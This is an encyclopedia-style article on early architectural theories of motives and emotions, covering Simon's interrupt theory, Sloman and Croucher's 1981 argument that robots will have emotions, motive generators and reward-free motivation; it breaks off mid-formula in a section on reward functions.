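# Architectural theories of motives and emotions in early robot research

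## Programs with a single goal and Herbert Simon's theory of interrupts

Architectural theories of motives and emotions explain wanting, deciding and getting upset in terms of the architecture of a mind or program, meaning its parts, what each part does and how the parts affect one another. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and psychology developed these theories between the 1960s and the 1990s. They asked what a person or a robot needs to cope with many goals, little time and an unpredictable world, and they answered by designing mechanisms that start, order, suspend and drop goals. In these theories, emotions arise when the mechanisms interfere with one another. The best-known statement of the view is a 1981 paper by Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, "Why robots will have emotions", but much of the groundwork is older. Herbert Simon's "Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition"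 (1967) described someone whose mind can do only a few things at a time but who still has to eat, drink, work and avoid danger.

### One goal at the top

Simon had helped build the programs whose limits he was writing about. With Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, he produced the Logic Theory Program in 1956. It proved theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics, and at least one of its proofs was shorter than theirs. The later General Problem Solver solved subproblems before larger ones and used means-ends reasoning, as Burck (1964) explained in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* magazine feature.

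A program with a single goal has one top-level motive, and all its other goals are means to it. A motive is a specification of something to be done, achieved, kept or prevented, which can influence what the system does. A *top-level motive* does not exist as a means to another motive. A *derived goal* is one that the system adopts as a means. When a proof-finding program receives a theorem, its top-level motive is to prove that theorem. Every intermediate formula it tries to reach is a derived goal, which serves no purpose once the proof is complete.

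People have many top-level motives at once. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) list this first among the features of human motivation, saying that no one can explain everything a person does by deriving it from a single goal. They call these motives "non-derivative" and connect them with whatever matters to an agent for its own sake, such as a moral or aesthetic preference, an attitude to somebody else or a political ideal.

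The psychologist Ulric Neisser had made a similar complaint in 1963, in a *Science* article called "The imitation of man by machine". He named three features of human thought that he found missing from every existing or planned program. He wrote that human thinking is part of a cumulative process of growth and development, and that it begins in a close association with emotions and feelings that it never quite loses. He also wrote that almost everything people do, including thinking, serves several motives at once. Simon quoted all three points and conceded that Neisser had described the visible differences correctly. Most programs did seem to have a single top-level goal, and emotion played almost no part in them. Simon left growth and development for another paper and addressed the other two objections. He added that his subject was human behaviour, not what computers can do, so his article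 presents a psychological theory that uses concepts from programming.

Alongside single-goal programs, the first years of AI produced a fairly high proportion of models with several goals, emotional processes and even personalities, according to a passage by the philosopher Margaret Boden that luccogzest quotes in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*. These models were too crude to teach anyone much about emotion, and researchers moved on to other topics because even the pursuit of one goal had proved hard to model. Newell gave a different explanation in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), writing that the contrast between reason and emotion had stayed in the background of AI partly because the field leaned towards engineering and valued useful functions such as problem-solving and learning. His one example of an early attempt to give machines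 emotion was a 1963 paper on "hot cognition" that Robert Abelson, a social psychologist, presented at a psychology conference. The two explanations are compatible, since the work could be difficult and also give few people in the field a reason to persist with it.

Sloman returned to this complaint in a textbook foreword, in the part that appears online as the Cogsweb Project's *'Noncognitive' States and Processes*. He observed that AI programs tend to be given one top-level goal, whereas people have wishes, dislikes, fears, principles and ambitions that interact with their planning and even with seeing an object or understanding a sentence. He called the complaint correct and important, and thought that a computational design could meet it. Simon had thought so too, and tried to show how in his article.

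### A mind that does a few things at a time

Simon starts with two assumptions that most computer models of thinking shared: that the central nervous system works serially, and that a tightly organised hierarchy of goals directs it.

"Serial" means that only a few things go on at a time, so the term has a definite meaning only once someone specifies what counts as a thing and how long a moment lasts. Simon sets the moment at a tenth of a second, because the simplest reflexes need about that long. He defines the thing as a "chunk", a single familiar symbol such as a digit or a short word. He claims that within a tenth of a second, the processes in the nervous system affect only about seven of the chunks in memory. Anything interesting takes a long chain of such steps. For example, memorising one pair of nonsense syllables can take thirty seconds, and little else can happen in the meantime.

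Part of his evidence is that attention covers only a few chunks at once. The other part is an argument about design. If two components run in parallel and each reads results from the other's memory, each needs a way to determine how recent those results are, and the more often the components interact, the tighter their timing has to be. Something must coordinate them, and Simon argues that the coordinator will work serially. Most human actions use a large part of the senses and muscles together, so they constantly need coordination. For example, people can pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs only if a supervising routine guides them.

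Not everyone accepted the premise that the mind works serially. Newell lists serial versus parallel processing among the disputes of 1955 to 1965 and says it returned around 1975 and again around 1980. Simon builds his theory of motives on the serial premise, but the theory only needs some scarce resource for which goals compete. Beaudoin and Sloman call for a design in which perceiving, acting and planning run concurrently, but they still assume scarcity, because a person cannot assess and plan for a large set of motives at once or be in two places at once.

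The hierarchy of goals consists of subroutines, which are programs that other programs call. Simon's example is a walk to the 1400 block of a street. The top program calls a routine for walking one block, then a routine for crossing an intersection, then checks whether the walker has arrived, and repeats these steps if not. The routine for walking a block is itself a loop of stepping with the left foot, stepping with the right foot, and checking for the corner. An interpreter, the part that carries out instructions, moves down through the levels until it reaches a step it can execute directly, and keeps track of its place at each level.

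This structure makes the system single-minded without further design. The left foot moves because the block routine called for a step, and the block routine runs because the top program called it. Everything the system does serves the top program. Human behaviour is different because hunger, fear or a sudden movement at the edge of vision can interrupt a person regardless of their current plan. A speaker who is explaining something also watches the listeners' faces and may be hoping to impress them or to be liked.

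### How a goal ends, and what happens to the others

If a system can work on only one goal at a time, the first goal to take hold of the processor could keep it for ever. Simon therefore describes four rules for stopping, which can be illustrated by a chess player looking for a move. Under the achievement rule, the search ends when the player finds checkmate. It may also end when the player finds a move that is good enough, such as one that wins at least a pawn, which Simon calls satisficing. Under the impatience rule, the search ends after a set amount of time, perhaps with the best move found so far. Under the discouragement rule, it ends when the player has tried a certain set of methods and all of them have failed. Designers can combine the four rules, and chess programs of the time already contained mechanisms of this sort.

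The simplest way to handle several goals is a queue, in which one goal starts after another ends. A drive such as hunger produces a goal, which the organism starts on at once if it is idle, or after its current program finishes if it is busy. Simon attaches two conditions. Satisfying all the drives must take, on average, a small fraction of the time available. Each goal must also arise early enough, so hunger has to start well before starvation, with a margin that depends on how much food the body stores and how long finding food usually takes. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, a fixed timetable can supplement or replace the queue.

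Simon's other way of serving several motives is to build more criteria into a single goal. A hungry gentleman dresses for dinner and uses a knife and fork to eat beef that somebody has bought legally and cooked. His behaviour has to meet all these criteria, and Simon sees no need to single out one as "the goal" to decide when to stop. One could equally well call dining in a dinner jacket the goal. The chess programs likewise weighed the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move. Simon concludes that existing programs looked single-minded largely because their programmers had oversimplified the criteria, and that the basic machinery for serving many motives already existed.

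That conclusion gives the chess programs too much credit. Safe pieces and a strong centre matter only because they help to win, so a program that weighs them against each other still has one top-level motive and a more detailed way of pursuing it. Simon partly admits the difference in a footnote, where he allows that satisfying hunger may in a sense be more fundamental than wearing the jacket. The queue is a better answer to Neisser because it can hold both hunger and the wish to finish a game of chess, although neither serves the other, which is what it means to have several top-level motives.

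### Deadlines and interrupts

So far, Simon has needed nothing that resembles emotion. He uses "motivation" to mean whatever controls attention at a given time, so a system with stopping rules and a queue already has motivation. However, a queue makes every new goal wait until the current program ends. This delay does no harm in a mild environment, but in a dangerous one the organism may die before it acts on an urgent goal.

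For goals with deadlines, the system needs an *interrupt*, a signal that suspends or redirects a running process. Simon states two requirements. First, some processing must go on all or nearly all the time to notice conditions that call for an interruption. This processing may run in parallel with the main task, or a serial processor may switch between the two fast enough to have the same effect. Second, the noticing program must be able to set the current program aside when it detects an urgent, high-priority need. The system may later resume the suspended program or abandon it.

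At least one working program already used interrupts on a small scale. EPAM, Edward Feigenbaum and Simon's model of rote learning, learned syllables that appeared one after another on a revolving drum, as in memory experiments with human subjects. It detected when the drum turned and could interrupt its learning to process the new syllable.

Hunger and thirst need a slightly different kind of interrupt. In Simon's theory, each drive grows with the hours of deprivation, and it grows faster when the body's store is smaller. When a drive reaches its threshold, its goal becomes urgent and interrupts. Simon gives no figures, so those in the following illustration are invented.

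Suppose a man eats and drinks at 7:00 and then starts a fourteen-hour job. His thirst rises by 6 points an hour and interrupts his work when it reaches 30. His hunger rises by 2 points an hour and interrupts his work when it reaches 24. Drinking takes ten minutes and brings thirst back to zero.

| Time | Thirst | Hunger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 30 | 10 | Thirst interrupts; he drinks and returns to work at 12:10 |
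| 17:10 | 30 | about 20 | Thirst interrupts again; he is back at work by 17:20 |
| 19:00 | 10 | 24 | Hunger interrupts; he stops to eat |

With only a queue and no interrupts, the goal of drinking would wait until the job ends at 21:00, when his thirst would be at 84. If he collapses when his thirst reaches 60, he would collapse at 17:00 with the goal still in the queue.

Each drive needs its own threshold because drives rise at different rates. With the same figures, if finding water can take three hours, thirst will rise another 18 points during the search, so the interrupt must come at 42 or lower. In general, the threshold can be no higher than *L* − *rs*, where *L* is the level at which harm begins, *r* is the hourly rise and *s* is the longest search to allow for, in hours. Hunger rises by only 6 points in a three-hour search, so its threshold can be much closer to the level at which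 harm begins.

If hunger and thirst in this illustration had crossed their thresholds in the same minute, Simon's article would give no rule for choosing between them. It mentions high-priority needs but doesn't explain how a system determines priority at a given moment. Sloman's later notions of insistence and filters address that problem.

Simon distinguishes three classes of urgent need: bodily needs, uncertain events in the environment, and associations from memory. People detect uncertain events through what he calls "loud" stimuli, which may be sounds, sights or other sensations. They are most likely to notice such a stimulus when it is both intense and unexpected. A memory association can also be loud, as when a thought arouses anxiety and interrupts whatever the person was doing. Simon thus allows an interrupt to begin without any trigger in the environment or the body.

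### From interrupts to emotion

Simon bases the link between interrupts and emotion on the effects of sudden, intense stimuli on people and animals. These stimuli disturb the brain's electrical rhythms, which Simon takes to be an interruption of the interpreter in which a new hierarchy of goals replaces the old one. They also arouse the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heartbeat and sweating, and people usually have this arousal in mind when they speak of emotion. People also report feeling afraid, startled or angry when they experience such stimuli.

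In Simon's account, the change in the brain is the first of these effects, and it produces the bodily arousal. Simon's evidence is that animals still show normal emotional behaviour after researchers have destroyed much of the connection between the central and autonomic nervous systems. If arousal caused the behaviour, cutting the connection should have stopped it. The feelings come last, and Simon assumes that they arise from internal stimuli that the aroused body sends back.

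Simon is inconsistent about how closely interruption and emotion are linked. In the body of the article, he says the evidence points to "a close connection" between the interrupt system and much of what people call emotional behaviour. In the conclusion, he equates the two, writing of "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion". The evidence supports the first version better. EPAM breaks off its work whenever the drum turns, and no one would call that an emotion, so interruption alone cannot be enough. Simon concedes in a footnote that the word "emotion" covers varied phenomena, and that his theory probably leaves out the intense feeling that music can produce, where the bodily arousal does not come from an interruption.

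Following the psychologist Donald Hebb, Simon held that an emotional stimulus more often interrupts behaviour than disrupts it, and that the response that follows is mostly adaptive, through heredity or learning. He therefore did not regard emotion as a breakdown of reason. A trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching drops what he is doing and carries out a long, orderly sequence of actions. Disruption occurs when a stimulus is both intense and persistent, so that it keeps interrupting the response to it. The soldier would start for cover, break off, start again and never arrive. The same mechanism produces both outcomes, depending on whether the response has enough time to run. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place Simon in a line of "conflict theories", which they trace from John Dewey through Sloman and Croucher to their own work. These theories all hold that emotions accompany interruptions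 and discrepancies among multiple goals.

### What learning changes

With experience, a stimulus may gain or lose its power to interrupt, and the organism may learn a better response to it. Simon therefore predicts that emotion will fade as a situation becomes familiar. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. With practice, the two tasks merge into one program for talking while keeping one's balance, and fewer interruptions are necessary. The rider also learns to correct a wobble once, instead of overcorrecting and causing another. But if a person is interrupted and still fails to meet the need, the painful result may make the next response hastier and less useful. Simon points out that the standard laboratory methods for producing neurosis in animals work by placing excessive real-time demands on them.

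Simon uses the same reasoning to explain why dealing with other people is so emotional. Urgent needs arise where the surroundings change quickly and unpredictably, and other people are the most changeable and consequential part of anyone's surroundings. As people grow up, they learn to recognise more signs in others' behaviour that deserve an interruption, which should make social life more emotional. They also learn to predict what others will do, which should make it calmer. An experienced salesman, for example, finds customers less of a strain once he can predict their replies. Simon admits that because these two effects oppose each other, his theory gives no definite prediction of their combined effect. He adds from common observation that emotion in company seems to increase through adolescence and then slowly decline, which is consistent with his theory, though several other patterns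 would be too.

Simon's treatment of learning without reward yields firmer predictions. Psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s argued about whether an animal learns about things that have no bearing on its current goals. Simon replies that motivation affects learning only by directing attention. Motives determine which goals are active and therefore which parts of the world the animal attends to. To learn about those parts, the animal needs to find out the results of its actions, but it needs no reward or punishment. A hungry rat can therefore learn where in a maze it gets an electric shock, because the shock interrupts its search for food. A hungrier rat should be harder to interrupt and should learn less of this kind. Rats with no pressing needs should learn most about features of the maze that bring neither reward nor punishment, and Simon finds the published experiments reasonably consistent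 with that.

### What Simon leaves out

Simon's theory is about attention. It explains why a person stops doing one thing and starts another, why the change is sometimes useful and sometimes ruinous, and why practice makes it rarer. It does not explain what fear or anger feels like. Simon only assumes that feelings follow from bodily arousal, and he states openly that he will largely ignore both. Neisser's objection concerned feelings as well as emotions, so Simon answers it only in part. He also ran no new program, but argued that the pieces already existed separately in EPAM and the chess programs and were easy to extend.

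Simon says little about where motives come from. Hunger and thirst grow over time, and loud noises come from outside, but ambitions, principles and likings fit neither pattern. Sloman takes up the subject in the Cogsweb Project foreword, asking what processes can produce new motives and how a system should represent them and select among them. In the next section, *Conceptual Analysis*, he suggests that a system with many kinds of motive will generate processes that disturb one another, and that emotional states may be such disturbances.

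## The 1981 argument that robots will have emotions

Aaron Sloman came to AI from philosophy. His 1962 doctoral thesis was about Immanuel Kant's claim that mathematicians discover necessary truths that neither experiments nor definitions could give them. By 1981 he was working at the University of Sussex, where he and Monica Croucher wrote two papers about emotion. They presented *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) to AI researchers at an international conference in Vancouver. The University of Sussex published the companion paper, *You Don't Need a Soft Skin to Have a Warm Heart*, in its research report series the same year.

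In the abstract of the conference paper, Sloman and Croucher describe emotions as complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. Fulfilling or violating a motive, in reality or in imagination, can disturb processes that other motives have started. So can triggering a motive generator, a mechanism that produces new motives under certain conditions. They conclude that understanding emotions requires first understanding motives, which leads to studying the architecture of a whole mind. Sloman had already sketched such an architecture.

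### The 1978 sketch of a mind

The sketch is in chapter 6 of Sloman's *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), and an early version dates from 1972. Sloman wanted to explain how people cope flexibly with spilt milk, lost keys or illegible handwriting. He analysed ordinary words such as "notice", "surprised" and "careless", and concluded that a system with this flexibility must be able to act on several motives. It must also notice things it was not looking for, break off or change what it is doing, and relate new facts to purposes it is not currently pursuing. For example, someone who needs both a screwdriver and something to eat with may be more likely to see that a table knife could turn a screw than someone looking only for a screwdriver.

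In Sloman's design, a motivational store holds desires, fears, principles and plans. A central administrator selects some of the unfulfilled purposes and searches a catalogue of resources for procedures that would serve them. For example, if the purpose is to go to Liverpool and there is no plan for doing so, the administrator looks for a procedure for planning journeys, which might start with finding an atlas. An index records which processes serve which purposes. If the traveller wanted to visit a friend in Liverpool and the friend turns up at the door, the index shows that the search for an atlas served only that visit, so the system can stop searching.

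The system learns of such events through monitors, programs that watch the surroundings or the system's own structures while other processes run. General-purpose monitors constantly apply simple tests, such as whether anyone is calling the system's name or whether something has moved across the retina. Special-purpose monitors apply more complex tests for a particular reason, such as spotting danger signals in a difficult person's behaviour. Both kinds can cause a running process to stop or change. The general-purpose ones raise so many false alarms that the system will often ignore them.

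Simon's interrupts served urgent needs. Sloman's monitors can also interrupt a task because the system has found an easier way to do it or has achieved some other purpose by accident, so interruption helps the system to be creative as well as to survive.

Sloman wrote little about emotion in the chapter. Near the end, he admitted that he had not explained moods and emotions, and suggested that an explanation would involve "disturbances of the central processes". His example was feeling startled, which sometimes happens when a sudden awareness of danger causes a rapid, automatic reorganisation of plans. In a note added in 2001, he linked the chapter to the paper with Croucher. He explained that a system that must act in real time needs interrupts, and that their potential to disturb current activity is closely connected with emotional states.

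Sloman had not built this system. He believed existing expertise made it possible in principle, but said his description was not detailed enough for experienced programmers to build it.

### The argument step by step

Sloman's most compact statement of the argument is Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, a message to the online discussion group comp.ai. Brian Yamauchi, of the University of Rochester, had suggested that emotions might emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world. Sloman agreed, replied that he and Croucher had argued for this in 1981, and credited the key idea to Simon. With some detail from the 1981 abstract, the argument has six steps:

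1. An intelligent robot has many motives, and they often change.
2. It has limited resources, so it cannot deal with all its motives at once or think about each one for as long as it likes.
3. It lives in a complex and largely unpredictable world.
4. To act in time, it needs mechanisms that let one process interrupt or alter another.
5. These mechanisms can also produce states in which one process disturbs another.
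6. Some of these states are emotional states.

It follows that a robot of this kind can get into emotional states even if nobody designed it to have them.

For example, a robot that works in a hotel kitchen at night might have to order food, wash dishes, keep its battery charged and prevent fires. While it is working out the next day's order, a monitor signals smoke. The monitor only measures how cloudy the air is, because a proper analysis would take minutes and a fire spreads quickly. The robot stops working on the order and searches the kitchen, but finds only steam from the dishwasher. It returns to the order but breaks off again whenever more steam escapes, and by morning the order is still unfinished. The robot has behaved much as an anxious person might, although nobody wrote a program for anxiety and every part worked as its designer intended.

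The argument applies only to robots with many motives, so "robots" in the title can't include an arm that only welds car doors. Sloman expected intelligent robots to have many motives for the reason he gave in 1978, that people use new facts creatively because they have several purposes to relate them to. This is a good reason to give a robot many motives, but it doesn't prove that intelligence requires more than one.

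Sloman argued in 1978 that faster computers would not remove the limits on resources, because a large store of knowledge needs an index and no index is perfect. Perception has a similar problem. If a system applied every analysis it knew to everything it sensed, it would then have to search another enormous store of results. However, the argument depends on how fast the robot thinks compared with how fast its surroundings change. If it could review all its motives in a hundredth of a second, and nothing around it changed in less than a minute, it would have little need for crude shortcuts. It takes both limited resources and an unpredictable world to create the need for interrupts.

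The fourth step seems sound for any robot that meets the first three conditions, even if its designer replaces interrupts with regular reviews of all its motives. Quick reviews would work, but they would do the same job as interrupts because they could still pull the robot away from its current task. If each review is slow, the robot needs a monitor, which is a quick test for when a review is worth the time.

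The next step in the argument, from useful interruption to disturbance, depends on the monitors being crude. A monitor that always judged correctly would interrupt only when the robot gained by it. But careful judgement takes time, and the robot has monitors because time is short. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, says the interrupting process is often "a fast and therefore relatively stupid process". Mistakes are always possible in such a design, but the argument does not establish how often they will happen. Designers can reduce their effect, for instance by allowing interruptions at very few points in well-practised routines.

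The title of the 1981 paper is stronger than its argument. In 2004, Sloman wrote that the mechanisms would inevitably produce the *possibility* of emotional states, just as any car that can move can crash, though many never do. A robot that works for years in a confusing place will probably get into such a state at some point, but that prediction depends on its circumstances as well as its design.

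The last step is the weakest because, as Simon's syllable-learning program EPAM showed, a system can interrupt itself without any emotion. In the 1981 abstract, Sloman and Croucher describe a narrower case, in which the disturbance comes from fulfilling or violating a motive or from triggering a motive generator. The kitchen robot fits this description because smoke is a sign of something it is trying to prevent, but it is harder to say whether the robot is really anxious.

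Sloman later doubted that such questions always have answers. In his 2004 paper, he complains that the everyday word "emotion" mixes up motives, attitudes, moods and other states, and he doubts that ordinary concepts are definite enough to settle whether a fly that escapes a swat is afraid. He proposes that researchers describe an architecture, work out which states it can support, and treat emotions as a fuzzy subset of those states. Under this approach, the last step of the 1981 argument is partly a decision about how to use a word. Someone who reserves "emotion" for episodes of bodily change could accept the first five steps and still reject the conclusion.

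Sloman points out that a single example is enough to prove that something can occur, although it may be hard to check that people have described the example correctly. If a robot designed without emotions got into a state that everyone agreed to call anxiety, that would prove that these mechanisms can produce emotions, but not that every robot with many motives will have them. A robot that met the first three conditions but whose processes could never disturb one another would be evidence against that stronger claim.

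### Feelings, bodies and mathematical disappointment

In his 1990 message, Sloman distinguished having an emotion from feeling it. To feel its emotions, a system needs extra mechanisms that monitor its own states. These would fit easily into the 1978 design, whose monitors could already track the system's internal structures. The kitchen robot would need such self-monitoring to detect that it kept abandoning its order and perhaps do something about it.

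Simon assumed that feelings come from stimuli inside an aroused body, whereas Sloman attributes them to mechanisms that monitor the mind. Sloman states this in one sentence without arguing for it, and anyone who thinks a feeling is more than information about one's own state would want an argument.

Sloman wrote that a machine with the full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled, would need either a physiology like ours or simulated feedback loops that serve the same function. But he thought that an almost disembodied intelligence with the right architecture could feel excited about a deep mathematical discovery, then sorrowful and disappointed when it failed. The title of the companion paper, which mentions soft skins and warm hearts, suggests a similar view.

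The mathematical example also means that "an unpredictable world" must include the system's own future discoveries. A theorem-proving program's surroundings may never change, but the program cannot predict how its own work will turn out. Sloman's 1978 design allows for this. A mathematician looking for a proof can set up special-purpose monitors for intermediate results that would make the proof easy or show that no proof exists. Finding that no proof exists would defeat the current purpose and every plan that depended on it.

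Sloman's message also touched on symbol grounding, the debate about whether a machine's symbols need causal connections to outside things to have meaning. He called the debate largely a red herring because he believed that causal contact with a physical environment matters for only some possible designs for intelligent mechanisms.

Sudden alarm fits the 1981 argument more easily than grief or jealousy, which can last for years. In his 2004 paper, Sloman treats these longer emotions as dispositions that show only occasionally, when there is a reminder or when other demands on attention die down. A grieving person can concentrate on work for an afternoon and still be grieving. An emotional state may therefore be a tendency to disturb other processes, even when it isn't disturbing any.

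### Having emotions and needing them

In 1990, Sloman wrote that the mechanisms an intelligent agent needs can "INCIDENTALLY" generate emotional states (the capitals are his). If he is right, a robot could have emotions without designers adding an emotional component. The argument also doesn't imply that emotions make the robot more intelligent. Similarly, a car engine gives off heat whenever it runs, but designing it to produce more heat wouldn't make the car go faster.

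Others made the stronger claim that emotions are necessary. Moffat, Frijda and Phaf (1993), in *Analysis of a model of emotions*, reported a view that emotions are essential to agents with limited resources in a dangerous and uncertain world. However, they listed Sloman among the theorists who don't share the belief that emotions are useful but agree that they arise incidentally.

Sloman complained in 2004 that many people had misread the 1981 paper as claiming that intelligence requires emotions. He called this wishful thinking, and argued that the claim is either trivial or false, depending on the meaning of "emotion". If the word covers all goals and preferences, the claim is only that action requires motivation, which David Hume noted in the eighteenth century and which needs no experiments to establish. If the word means states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, the claim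 is false, because such states can interfere with sensible decisions.

Sloman found a similar mistake in *Descartes' Error* (1994), a widely read book by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. By Sloman's account, Damasio starts from the fact that damage to the frontal lobes impairs both intelligence and emotion, and concludes that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman replies that the two might depend on some of the same mechanisms without either depending on the other. Similarly, a power cut stops both a refrigerator and a radio, but the refrigerator does not need the radio. This reply shows that Damasio's conclusion does not follow from his premise, but the conclusion could still be true, and he might have better evidence for it.

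The 2004 paper is consistent with the 1981 argument. Sloman had already called emotional states incidental in 1990, four years before Damasio's book appeared, so that debate did not make him retreat from an earlier view. But his premises make the misreading easy to understand. If intelligence in a fast-changing world requires certain mechanisms, and those mechanisms always make emotional states possible, then any robot that is intelligent in such a world must be capable of emotion. Sloman accepts this and denies only that the emotions contribute to the intelligence.

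This denial depends on which interruptions count as emotions. If a real fire broke out in the hotel kitchen, the same monitor would make the robot drop its order in time to put the fire out. Simon would probably have called that response emotional, since he thought most emotional responses were useful. If helpful interruptions count as emotions too, some emotions do what the fourth step of the argument requires. Sloman used the word more narrowly, for states in which one part of the mind interferes with the normal functioning of another, which excludes these helpful interruptions.

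## Where motives come from

The 1981 argument starts with a robot that has many motives and keeps acquiring new ones. A planner can supply the derived goals, but top-level motives need another source, and in Sloman's designs they come from motive generators. Few other researchers studied the problem. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) found many theories and systems for achieving goals, but far fewer that address how and why an intelligent machine should form them.

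### Motive generators and reflexes

A low battery, a crying child or a new belief, such as that a friend is ill, may trigger a motive generator. The generator outputs a specification, for example that the battery should be full, with no instructions for movement. A planner may later work out how to fulfil the specification, or the system may never act on it.

A reflex goes straight from the condition to the behaviour. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1989), in *Notes on Cognitive Theories of Motivation*, illustrated the difference with a program that reasons in logic. The program has a store of sentences that serve as its beliefs. A subroutine watches the store for any sentence of the form *decide_to_do(x)* and performs the action *x* when one appears. McCarthy's simplest rule for eating is:

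- *empty_stomach* implies *decide_to_do(eat)*

A program with only this rule decides to eat whenever its stomach is empty, and McCarthy says one could regard it as having no desires. If someone asked it whether it was hungry, it would not say yes, because its store contains no such sentence. He then splits the rule in two:

- *empty_stomach* and *other conditions* imply *want(eat)*
- *want(eat)* and *other conditions* imply *decide_to_do(eat)*

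Here *want(eat)* works as a motive, and the rule that produces it is a very simple motive generator. McCarthy thought the change, though not logically fundamental, might be essential in practice, because an empty stomach should not always produce a desire to eat, and that desire should not always lead straight to eating.

The intermediate step also reduces the number of rules. If three conditions can make someone want to eat (an empty stomach, the smell of bread and the sight of other people eating) and there are three ways to get food (cooking, going to a café and asking a friend), linking each condition directly to each action takes nine rules. With *want(eat)* in between, six are enough. Unlike a reflex, a want can also stay in the store while the system is busy, so the system can compare it with other wants or plan for it later.

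### Sloman's classification of motivators

Sloman developed the 1981 argument further in a 1987 paper, "Motives, Mechanisms and Emotions". Beaudoin and Sloman report that he used *motivator* there for anything that tends to produce, modify or select actions in the light of beliefs. Motivators include motives, motive generators and *motive comparators*, which are mechanisms or rules that rank motives or choose between them. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) reports that Sloman's early work calls a motive "first-order" if it directly specifies a goal. Generators and comparators are "second-order" because they produce other motives or settle conflicts between them.

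A woman's affection for her brother can act as a motive generator. When she hears that he has lost his job, her affection produces a wish that he will find another. This wish is a top-level motive because she has it for his sake. Her plan to phone a former colleague about a vacancy is a derived goal. If the phone call clashes with a deadline at work, a rule such as "family comes before work" can act as a comparator.

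Top-level motives can also arise by accident. Luck and d'Inverno quote Sloman's remark that a subgoal sometimes "comes to be valued as an end" because the system has lost the information about its purpose. A man might start saving money to buy a house, give up on the house, and go on saving for the rest of his life. If a system has an index of purposes, as Sloman's 1978 design does, a faulty entry could turn a derived goal into a top-level one without any motive generator.

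Comparators do not need to give every motive a number. Beaudoin and Sloman describe a committee member whose norm is never to tolerate discrimination on irrelevant grounds. When he notices that a proposal would discriminate in this way, he opposes it or tries to change it without having to calculate how bad it is. They also argue that often only a partial ordering of motives is possible. One goal may be good for a person's health and another for their friendships, and even if each could be scored on its own scale, there may be no common scale for comparing them. They write that a common scale would make people's preferences transitive (anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C), which they consider contrary to the facts.

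The argument from transitivity is weaker than the example of the committee member. A person who seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A may have become hungrier or more tired between choices, and a numerical scale that changes with the person's state could produce the same pattern. But the committee example shows that a system can choose between actions without a common scale, which matters for the later dispute about reward.

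Sloman's scheme also allows generators that make new generators. Suppose a woman moves to a town and gradually becomes a supporter of its football club. From then on, every match gives her a new wish for the club to win. Her loyalty is a new motive generator, so something in her must have produced it. An earlier mechanism might have produced that one, but the chain has to begin with built-in generators that came from evolution or a designer.

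In *Motives and Emotions in a General Learning System*, Wallace (1983) asked which of a system's motivational and emotional processes are innate, how the system learns additional motives by interacting with its environment, and how motives and learning then influence each other. A generator that makes generators is one possible mechanism for such learning. Designers who include one choose the system's first generators, but not each motive the system will have after years of experience.

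### A small agent that expects no reward

None of this explains why a motive generator produces one motive instead of another. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, an article in an American Philosophical Association newsletter, Sloman (2009) used the term *architecture-based motivation* for motives that a mechanism produces simply by operating, with no reward expected from fulfilling them. He presented a small design for an agent to oppose the common view that people and animals want whatever they expect to be rewarding.

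The agent's perception fills a store of beliefs. A copier copies a recent change in the beliefs into a store of desires. A chooser picks one of the desires, and a planner finds a way to fulfil it and acts.

For example, a robot might be at a table when a child pushes a red block from the left side of the table to the right.

| Part | What it does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Records the child's push | Belief: the block moved from left to right |
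| Copier | Finds this recent change and copies it | Desire: the block moves from left to right |
| Chooser | Picks the only desire in the store | Nothing new |
| Planner | Notices that the block is already on the right | Derived goals: bring the block back to the left, then push it to the right |

The robot carries the block back and pushes it across the table. Its desire to see the block move is a top-level motive, and it brings the block back only to satisfy that desire. The designer wrote no instruction about blocks. If the child had opened a drawer instead, the robot would have wanted to open the drawer.

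No part of the robot computes a reward. The copier checks only whether a change is recent. The chooser has nothing to weigh when there is only one desire, and when there are several it can pick one at random or take the latest. The planner looks for actions that lead to the desired change, without estimating how pleasant or useful the change will be. It also has to check whether it has succeeded, but it uses the result only to decide when to stop. Someone might call this result a reward, but it does not affect which desires the copier produces next, so repeated success or failure would not make the robot more or less inclined to push blocks.

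If the copier also responds to changes that the robot causes, carrying the block back will create another desire, and the robot may move the block to and fro repeatedly. This may look pointless, but the robot may also find out how hard it has to push, how far blocks slide and what happens at the edge of the table. Young children repeat actions similarly. Sloman suggested in 1978 that a system could add its unanswered questions to its store of purposes and experiment to answer them, and he found it hard to see how infants could learn so much without some drive of this kind. This robot would learn about blocks without a desire to learn, but it would need to notice the results of its actions, as Simon's account of learning without reward also requires.

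### The case for reward

The strongest support for the opposing view comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximize its total future reward. Later rewards usually count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. A *reward function* determines how much reward each situation brings.

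Diagrams of reward-driven agents usually show rewards coming from outside the agent. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call this picture seriously misleading for animals, whose reward signals always come from inside the body, for example from the dopamine system. They conclude that all rewards are internal. Food is rewarding because animals evolved to reward themselves for eating, and play and exploration could have become rewarding in the same way. A supporter of reward-based theories can therefore say that a child who pushes a block for no prize does so because children find moving things rewarding in itself.

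To explain why an agent has a particular reward function, Singh and colleagues distinguish reward from *fitness*. The agent learns from its rewards, while fitness measures how well its whole life has gone, and the agent never has to know the measure. They define the optimal reward function as

*r\** = the *r* that maximises the average of *F(h)*,

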